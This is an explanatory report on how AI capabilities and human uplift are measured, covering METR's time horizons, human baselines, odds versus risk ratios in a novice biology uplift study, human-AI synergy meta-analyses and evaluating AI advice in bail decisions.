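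### METR's time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark has no clear relation to 60% on another, so scores are a poor way to track AI progress over many years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

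They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing an error in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. It takes eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip.

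METR then timed people doing the tasks. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens and voices to deter cheating, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Its own employees did the tasks that take only seconds, on a web page that timed them precisely.

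The researchers used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the rest. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* values). For 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%, METR had no usable human time and relied on its researchers' estimates.

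For seven machine-learning research tasks, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and their average score became the threshold the AI had to reach. They were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised that threshold.

Next, each AI attempts every task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

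$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes people time *t*. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and β to match the AI's successes and failures as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to use in terms of odds:

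$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has 4 to 1 odds of success on a 30-minute task, an 80% chance, and 1 to 4 odds on an eight-hour task, a 20% chance. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real AIs were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

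A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it can do. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon cannot be converted directly into time saved at work.

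### Current measurements

Horizons have grown very quickly. In the 2025 paper, o3 had the longest, at about 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra warned against taking that number literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set of tasks was running out of problems hard enough to tell strong models apart. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

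METR published new measurements with longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

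Much of the evidence for such long horizons rests on estimated human times. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. The November tasks include some with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing several professionals on a week-long task is expensive, and many of them would fail the task. The human baseline is therefore weakest for the long tasks now needed to measure the strongest AI systems.

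### How conventions change the horizon

Even with timed attempts, researchers can calculate quite different task lengths from the same data. Suppose five people try a task. Three succeed, after one, two and four hours, and two give up after five hours. The fastest time is one hour. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, and the arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. If the two failures count as "more than five hours", the median of all five attempts is four hours. An AI that completes this task half the time could have a horizon from one to four hours, depending only on which of these measures researchers use.

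METR prefers the geometric mean because one very slow person affects it less, and because it predicts AI success better. METR drops failed attempts partly because it has too few attempts to estimate how people's chance of success grows with time, and partly because it believes many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI, such as boredom. Dropping failed attempts still makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which makes AI time horizons look shorter than they are too.

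ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the failures included. Researchers at METR have tested other changes, and the sizes of the effects are:

| Change to the method | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | Average human times about 25% longer | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
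| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models' horizons 10–15% shorter | METR |
| Correcting for random error in task lengths | Top models' horizons perhaps 30% shorter, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | METR |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Recent models' horizons up to 35% shorter | METR |
| Timing a project's maintainers instead of contractors | Human times 5 to 18 times shorter | Kwa and colleagues |

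Random error matters because human times vary so much. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of tasks that appear extremely long. This exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models, while omitting failed attempts has the opposite effect. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

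Because of the way the curve is fitted, a better record can produce a shorter horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. A handful of tasks can matter as much as the curve. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the same model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on the machine-learning research tasks among them.

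### Whose working time counts

The choice of people has the largest effect in the table. METR gave outside contractors real problems from one of its software projects and compared their times with those of the project's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were skilled, but they did not know the code. If contractors need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a task that takes a contractor two hours takes a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

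This comparison covered only five problems, so the exact ratio could easily differ elsewhere. Still, the AI models' results on them were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. A manager who assumes it would take an experienced colleague two hours will expect far too much of the AI.

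Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's recordings suggest a possible reason. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, and that time depends little on how hard the task itself is.

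### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3.

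Errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, so that tasks ten times longer appeared only eight times longer, the doubling time would look about 11% longer than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Kwa and colleagues found a larger error of this type when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Using these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The estimates were shorter than the time contractors need, especially for the easiest repairs, which made weaker models' horizons look too short and later improvement look too fast.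 METR thinks this may explain the difference in doubling times.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, changing the human times for 26 of those. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

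### Should AI be compared with human success rates?

METR also calculated a time horizon for the people it had timed, using the same method as for the AI models. Their horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Since o3's horizon was 110 minutes, a literal reading would be that AI had already overtaken the professionals whose times METR used to measure task length.

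METR thinks the human figure is artificially low. The contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a task for an easier one. Some lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others gave up for no clear reason. METR expected people with eight hours to have a horizon of about eight hours, and it attributes much of the shortfall to how it paid the contractors.

Some critics argue that the human success rates should be part of the comparison anyway. If skilled people complete fewer than half of the longest tasks, it is odd to ask an AI to complete half of them before calling it human-level. They would instead find the longest task on which the AI is still at least as reliable as people. If the human curve has horizon *h*ₚ and slope βₚ, the two curves cross at task length *t*\*:

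$$\ln t^*=\frac{\beta\ln h-\beta_p\ln h_p}{\beta-\beta_p}$$

Suppose that people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.6, and an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. The curves cross at about three hours, so the AI is more reliable on shorter tasks and people are more reliable on longer ones. If the AI kept its two-hour horizon but had a slope of 0.7, the curves would cross at 11 hours. At a slope of 0.65 they would cross at 63 hours, and at 0.6 the AI would be ahead at every length.

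The critics are right that a 50% success rate has no special connection to human ability. But their alternative depends heavily on the slopes, which are hard to measure. METR predicted results on unseen tasks better when it gave all AI models the same slope than when it estimated one for each. Their comparison would also count contractors who left for better-paid tasks as unable to do the work. Paying people well to persist with long tasks would give both sides better evidence than reanalyzing the existing attempts.

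### Baselines set by professional standards

Some researchers ask whether the AI's work would be good enough for an employer instead of timing people. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

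This is consistent with METR's horizon of about a working week, because METR's scale mostly uses well-defined tasks that software can score, whereas an employer may reject work that passes every automatic test. METR's November report also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

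However, a standard set by insiders has its own bias, because an able professional from outside can fall short of it. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, the maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's work. On one problem, a maintainer earned full marks after 20 minutes, while a contractor worked for 113 minutes and earned a quarter of the marks. To find out whether an AI is worse than a competent freelancer, researchers would have to give freelancers the same tasks and have the same judges grade all the work without knowing who did it.

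### What researchers disclose about their baselines

Later users can judge a baseline only if its makers describe it. McCaslin and colleagues' standard, STREAM, sets out what AI companies should report when they compare an AI with people on a chemical or biological benchmark:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many there were and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
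| Results | Suitable summary statistics, such as the mean | The margin of error, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available, such as the internet | How the researchers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

A company that reports no human baseline should explain why. Good reasons include legal obstacles, high cost, or AI scores so far above those of experts that the comparison would add nothing. The company should then offer another reference point, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of experts or the score of a more capable AI. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with other models can hide a dangerous level of ability, because each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last.

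Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, which predate it. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports included expert scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert scores. The virology comparison is less certain than it looks, because Gemini took the easier version of the test.

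Documentation is poor in other fields too. Kang and colleagues examined the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks of questions about images, and only 49 reported a human baseline. Of these, 28 gave a score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the tests may have been run carefully, but that readers can't tell from the papers.

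Three of the benchmarks in their own experiment had a published human score. They compared these scores with results from their most favorable condition, in which people read the question first and had unlimited time. On Winoground, which tests whether people can match captions to images, their participants scored 87.5%, close to the published 89.5%. They scored 82.5% on MMVP, compared with a published 95.7%, and 61% on V\*, which asks about small details in large images, compared with a published 99%. The scores are not strictly comparable because the experiment used only a sample of each benchmark's questions and changed some of the answer formats. Participants most likely scored lower on V\* because they could not enlarge the images, and some of the details may have been too small to see.

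## One experiment measured against unaided novices, experts and AI alone

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The researchers had novices solve biology problems with and without AI, and collected separate scores for experts and for AI systems working alone. The study therefore allows nearly all the comparisons in the invented laboratory task. All the work was on computers, whereas participants in the Active Site trial carried out procedures by hand.

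### Who worked on what

Ten of the 57 novices answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Most of these ten had degrees outside the sciences, in subjects such as English, film and psychology. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a coding task and to a group with or without AI, and most did only one task.

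| Task set | Novices | Tasks | Time limit per task | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | The 10 | 60 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | The 10 | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | The 10 | 40 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | The 10 | 28 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| World Class Biology | The 10 | 20 | 6 hours | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The 10 | 18 | 4 hours | 1 |
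| ABC-Bench | The 47 | 3 | 5 hours | 15 |
| Long-Form Virology | The 47 | 1 | 13 hours | 15 |

Control participants could search the web with Google's AI summaries switched off. Assisted participants could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic released it, Claude Opus 4. The study therefore measures the effect of spring 2025 models on people whom the researchers encouraged to use them.

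Each of the ten non-scientists served as their own comparison by alternating between tasks with and without AI. Unlike random assignment, alternation could let participants choose which tasks to do with AI, because they picked tasks from a shared list and could work out whether the next one would come with AI. The researchers left little room for such choices by giving the tests code names and telling participants to work on whichever test had the fewest completed tasks.

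The small number of people is a bigger weakness, because several hundred attempts by ten novices are better evidence about those ten than about novices in general. The novices may also have used what they learned in their tasks with AI when they worked unaided, which would make uplift look smaller. Secret chatbot use is less of a worry. Most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who worked on site and earned no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

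### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices got 5.1% of the questions right without AI and 27.7% with it. Researchers can express this gain in three standard ways. The names come from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness or a death, so "risk" here just means the chance of success. With *p*₀ for the control group's success rate and *p*₁ for the assisted group's:

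$$\text{risk difference}=p_1-p_0 \qquad \text{risk ratio}=\frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad \text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

| | Virology test | Pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 0.051 | 0.104 |
| Novices with AI | 0.277 | 0.413 |
| Experts | 0.222 | 0.310 |
| Risk difference | 23 points | 31 points |
| Risk ratio | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Odds ratio | 7.1 | 6.1 |

AI raised the score by more percentage points on the pathogen test, but by a larger factor on the virology test, where the starting score was lower. The measure therefore determines which test shows the larger gain.

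Two gains can also be equal on one scale and unequal on another. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of a treatment that raises one group's average from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both groups gain 5, but the first group's average doubles and the second's grows by a third. Conversely, *What’s the Risk* notes that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% has the same risk ratio as a rise from 45% to 90%.

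The risk ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. AI reduced the failure rate by about 24% on the virology test, from 94.9% to 72.3%, and by about 34% on the pathogen test, from 89.6% to 58.7%. When failures are counted, the pathogen test shows the larger effect on the ratio scale too. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures only inverts it, from 7.1 to 1/7.1.

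When few people succeed, a handful of answers can change the ratio a lot. Two people worked on each of the 60 virology questions, for a total of 120 attempts. If half of those were without AI, the control group's 5.1% is about three right answers. One more right answer would have lowered the risk ratio from 5.4 to about 4.2, and one fewer would have raised it to about 8.3. The risk difference would have changed by less than two percentage points either way.

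*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that the CONSORT guidelines, a standard for reporting medical trials, recommend giving relative and absolute measures together. A government needs the absolute difference to estimate how many more people would succeed. Ratios are more useful when a project has several steps, because the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step. If AI tripled the chance of success at each of two independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing both by nine.

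### "4.16 times more accurate"

Zhang and colleagues summarize their results by stating that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the assisted novices were roughly three and a half times as accurate. Anyone who knows the control group's success rate can convert an odds ratio (OR) into a risk ratio (RR):

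$$\text{RR}=\frac{\text{OR}}{1-p_0+p_0\,\text{OR}}$$

With *p*₀ at 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of about 3.6, and the interval becomes 2.4 to 5.3.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeated the larger number, describing assisted novices as "roughly 4x more accurate" without mentioning odds. The mistake is small because successes were rare, and for rare outcomes the odds and the success rate are almost the same.

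The odds ratio and the risk ratio can differ greatly when an outcome is common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes a hypothetical drug trial in which 85% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients survive. The odds ratio is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the assisted group scored 0.778 on one ABC-Bench task and the control group scored 0.167. If these are success rates, the risk ratio is 4.7 and the odds ratio is more than 17.

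### Floor and ceiling effects

Tasks can be too hard or too easy to reveal uplift. Statisticians call the first problem a floor effect, where people score at or near the minimum, and the second a ceiling effect, where they score at or near the maximum. *Implications for post critical illness trial design*, a study of recovery from sepsis, treats either effect as relevant if more than 15% of participants get the lowest or highest possible score.

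Both groups scored zero on another ABC-Bench task, but this is weak evidence that AI does not help with it. About 15 people tried the task, so the assisted group probably had seven or eight members. Even if each AI user had a one in three chance of success, a group of that size would have no successes about one time in 20.

The control group also scored near the bottom of the scale on the virology test. Participants took the harder version, which gives credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no others. Guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. A novice who had worked out most of an answer still scored nothing, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. By this measure, the assisted group was ahead at every half-hour checkpoint on all three tests with this format.

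When the control group already scores high, AI has little room to improve the result. If the control group scores 80%, even a perfect AI can add only 20 percentage points, and the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.25. Switching from a hard test to an easy one could therefore sharply lower the ratio even if the AI stayed the same.

Materials given to both groups can have a similar effect. Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which assisted novices did not do better than the control group. They scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone received a published paper that was central to the task, and Zhang and colleagues think this left less for the AI to contribute. This is not strictly a ceiling effect, because neither group was close to full marks. If the explanation is right, the result applies to people who already have the key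 source, and it may understate how much AI helps those who would have to find it.

### How much of the gap to experts did AI close?

A figure such as "23 points" means little to someone who does not know the test. One way to give it meaning is to express the gain as a share of the distance between novices and experts:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{assisted}-\text{control}}{\text{expert}-\text{control}}$$

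Zhang and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their scores. It is 0.226/0.171, or 132%, on the virology test and 0.309/0.206, or 150%, on the pathogen test. Both shares are above 100% because novices with AI scored higher than the experts. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.253 and experts 0.325, so AI closed only part of the gap.

The numerator comes from an experiment in which assisted and control novices took the same tests under the same time limits. The denominator, the expert score minus the control score, is less reliable because the experts worked under different conditions. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and colleagues, while novices had up to 90 minutes. The denominator therefore reflects both the experts' expertise and their shorter time.

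A modestly higher expert score would overturn the finding that novices with AI beat the experts, though not the finding that AI greatly improved the novices' scores. If experts given 90 minutes had scored 0.300 on the virology test instead of 0.222, the share of the gap closed would fall from 132% to 91%. At an expert score of 0.350, it would be 76%. Nobody knows how much the extra hour would have helped. Experts may have known most of their answers within minutes, or they may have needed the time to look things up.

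The share can also mislead when all the scores come from one study. If experts are barely better than novices at a task, dividing by the small gap turns a trivial gain into a large percentage. For example, if control novices score 20%, assisted novices 22% and experts 22%, AI has closed 100% of the gap by adding two percentage points. The share should always appear alongside the three scores used to calculate it.

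Cruces and colleagues define the share differently. Their experiment included people with and without AI in both education groups. They report that AI closed 75% of the performance gap between people with more and less education, meaning that the gap was a quarter as large among participants with AI as among those without it.

The formula above would give more than 100% for the same experiment, because less educated people with AI scored 1.242 standard deviations on the study's scale and more educated people without AI scored 0.548. The lower figure is the better guide to what happens to inequality when everyone gets the technology. The higher one is closer to what misuse researchers want to know, which is whether AI can stand in for training. Cruces and colleagues could calculate both because their participants all did the same task under the same conditions, which was not true of Zhang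 and colleagues' comparison with experts.

### Novices with AI against AI alone

AI systems working alone often beat the novices who were using AI:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average of models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best model) |

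On the molecular biology test, novices would have nearly doubled their score by handing in the AI's answers unchanged. They probably fell similarly short of the AI's own score on the virology test. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on that test's text-only questions. Novices who could use o3 and several other models scored only a quarter higher than the experts, although the novices answered a different selection of questions.

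A simple model shows how a person can make an AI's results worse. Let *p* be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly alone. Let *a* be the share of those right answers that end up in the person's submission, and *b* the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones. The assisted score is then

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

On LAB-Bench, the novices kept about 70% of the AI's right answers if they corrected none of its mistakes, and only 63% if they corrected a tenth. The novices may have lost some right answers by rejecting them, and others by asking the wrong question or choosing a weaker model.

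A person improves on the AI only if the mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they lose, which requires

$$p<\frac{b}{b+1-a}$$

Someone who keeps 90% of an AI's right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones improves accuracy as long as the AI alone is right less than 83% of the time. This person would raise an AI's accuracy from 70% to 78%, but would lower a better AI's accuracy from 95% to 88%. So as AI improves, a person with the same care and knowledge can start to make its results worse.

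Zhang and colleagues' record of how participants worked is consistent with this. About 83% of assisted participants said they checked the AI's output, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the AI also tended to do better, but this is only an association, and deference would help less on tasks where the AI is usually wrong.

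Humanity's Last Exam appears to be an exception, since assisted novices beat even the best model on it, but their lead may come down to a single question. The study used only 18 of the exam's questions. The novices' score of 0.278 matches five right answers, and the model's 0.211 is close to four. A few participants also found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

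The AI-alone comparison changes more than whether a person is involved. On the six written tests, the models answered from a single prompt with no worked examples, while participants could question several models for hours. A better AI-alone setup, with repeated attempts or searches, might have scored higher still. On Long-Form Virology, the researchers accidentally left some instructions out of the human version, so in the final part they graded people on only seven of the ten criteria they used for the AI. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts there, and the researchers scored refusals as zero.

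Refusals seem to have troubled participants less. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They inferred this from participants' notes, so some may have run into refusals and not mentioned them.

### Does the pattern hold in other experiments?

In a 2024 pooled analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone ("human augmentation") but not better than both people alone and AI alone ("human-AI synergy"). Zhang and colleagues found the same on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench.

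The 2024 analysis also suggests that synergy depends on whether people or the AI do better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The researchers who found a loss with fake hotel reviews also asked people to identify birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone got 81% right, and people with the AI got 90%.

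Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In terms of the formula, they would keep more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. If so, biology novices would be poorly placed to improve on a model that outscores experts.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a successor that covers only generative AI and updates itself. AI agents search for new papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and recalculate the results. The version of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers:

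| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The units are standard deviations, and the brackets give 95% intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. The intervals for the loss overlap a good deal, so the two analyses do not show that synergy has become worse.

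Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, have an AI-alone score. The gain and the loss in the newer analysis therefore describe largely different sets of experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. The analysis also excludes preprints, so it misses very recent work, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for any particular task.

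The synergy standard is also slightly too strict, because researchers compare the combination with the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have been inflated by chance. If people and AI are equally good and their scores have the same standard error, the higher score will exceed the true level by about 0.56 standard errors on average. This bias is small in large experiments but can matter in small ones, and it grows if researchers pick the best of many models.

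Giving people and AI different parts of a task may produce more synergy than having people review the AI's answers. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work this way showed more augmentation and synergy. *AutoAnalysis* presents this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may differ in other ways too.

### Judging AI alone when only people may decide

Zhang and colleagues could score an AI alone because every question had a known answer. In a court or a bank, people may be unwilling to let an AI decide alone, and the right answer often remains unknown even after the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases. It compares people alone, people with AI and AI alone, using a trial that includes only people alone and people with AI.

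The example comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other based on the person's age and criminal history. For each case, a lottery determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a new crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have committed one. Researchers can count only the first kind of error, because they never see what the people required to post bail would have done if released on a signature.

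The *difference* in unnecessary bails between the two groups is nevertheless measurable. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases in each group:

| Judge | Released, new crime | Released, no new crime | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the recommendation | 150 | 550 | 300 |
| With the recommendation | 155 | 585 | 260 |

Because of the lottery, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. With the recommendation, the judge released 35 more of them per 1,000 cases, and so must have imposed unnecessary bail on 35 fewer. Wrongful releases rose by five. The recommendation therefore prevented a net 30 mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown. This reasoning assumes that the recommendation affects people's behavior only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for instance, the judge told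 people their scores and this changed their behavior.

Researchers assess the AI alone by running it again on old cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) contrasts this with human decisions, since nobody can observe how the same judge would have decided the same case under the other condition. When the judge and the AI agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases do not affect the comparison. When the judge released someone against the AI's advice, the outcome is on record. The comparison is difficult when the judge required bail and the AI would have released the person.

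Suppose there are 100 such cases in 1,000. If all 100 people would have committed a new crime, the AI makes 100 more mistakes than the judge on them. If none would have, it makes 100 fewer. The method can therefore give only a range for the AI's error rate relative to the judge's, in this case 20 percentage points wide. In general, the width is

$$(1+\ell)\times\Pr(\text{judge requires bail and AI recommends release})$$

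where ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary bail relative to a wrongful release. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining outcomes from both groups of the trial, since the judge may release different people with and without the recommendation.

They applied the method to 1,891 real cases, using interim data that they present as an illustration. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The formula alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. In these data, the judge clearly did better than the formula if an unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. At lower ratios, the data were not enough to determine which was better.

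The researchers then had Llama 3, a language model that was not used in the trial, make recommendations for the same cases. It too would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. A simple scoring formula and an old language model are poor guides to how current AI would do, but researchers could test a newer model on these cases without running another trial.

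## Errors from using a human baseline as if it were a control group

Estimating uplift from a human baseline alone requires an extra assumption about how the baseline relates to what the AI's users would have done without it. People may take this shortcut because a baseline is often available before anyone has run an experiment with a control group. Four such shortcuts are common, and each requires a different assumption.

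### "The AI beats experts, so it will lift novices to expert level"

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions about troubleshooting experiments in the virologists' own specialties. METR (2026) cites this result in a note on lessons from the Active Site trial. Yet only 5% of the novices in that trial who had o3 and other leading models to help with laboratory work completed the core tasks, about the same share as in the control group. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but people with an expert's ability would surely have completed the tasks more than 5% of the time.

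The inference assumes that novices can ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and carry out good advice by hand. It also assumes that the AI is usually right, which outscoring experts does not show. On the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored only 44%, but the questions are so difficult that this was enough to beat 94% of experts.

The inference has held up better on written tests. In the Scale AI and SecureBio experiment, non-scientists using AI outscored experts on virology questions. But a test-taker can copy the AI's answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to act on its advice for weeks. Researchers have suggested three main reasons why success on the tests did not carry over to the laboratory: novices lacked physical skill, they prompted the AI poorly, or the AI gave them wrong advice.

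Written tests do not measure physical skills such as keeping a sample sterile. Hong and colleagues report that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices often needed to see a technique rather than read about it. But the results for growing cells count against this explanation. The researchers had expected that task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group succeeded. AI also seemed to help most with that task, in which the assisted group succeeded about six days earlier. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists help with tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice, among the signs of a modest benefit.

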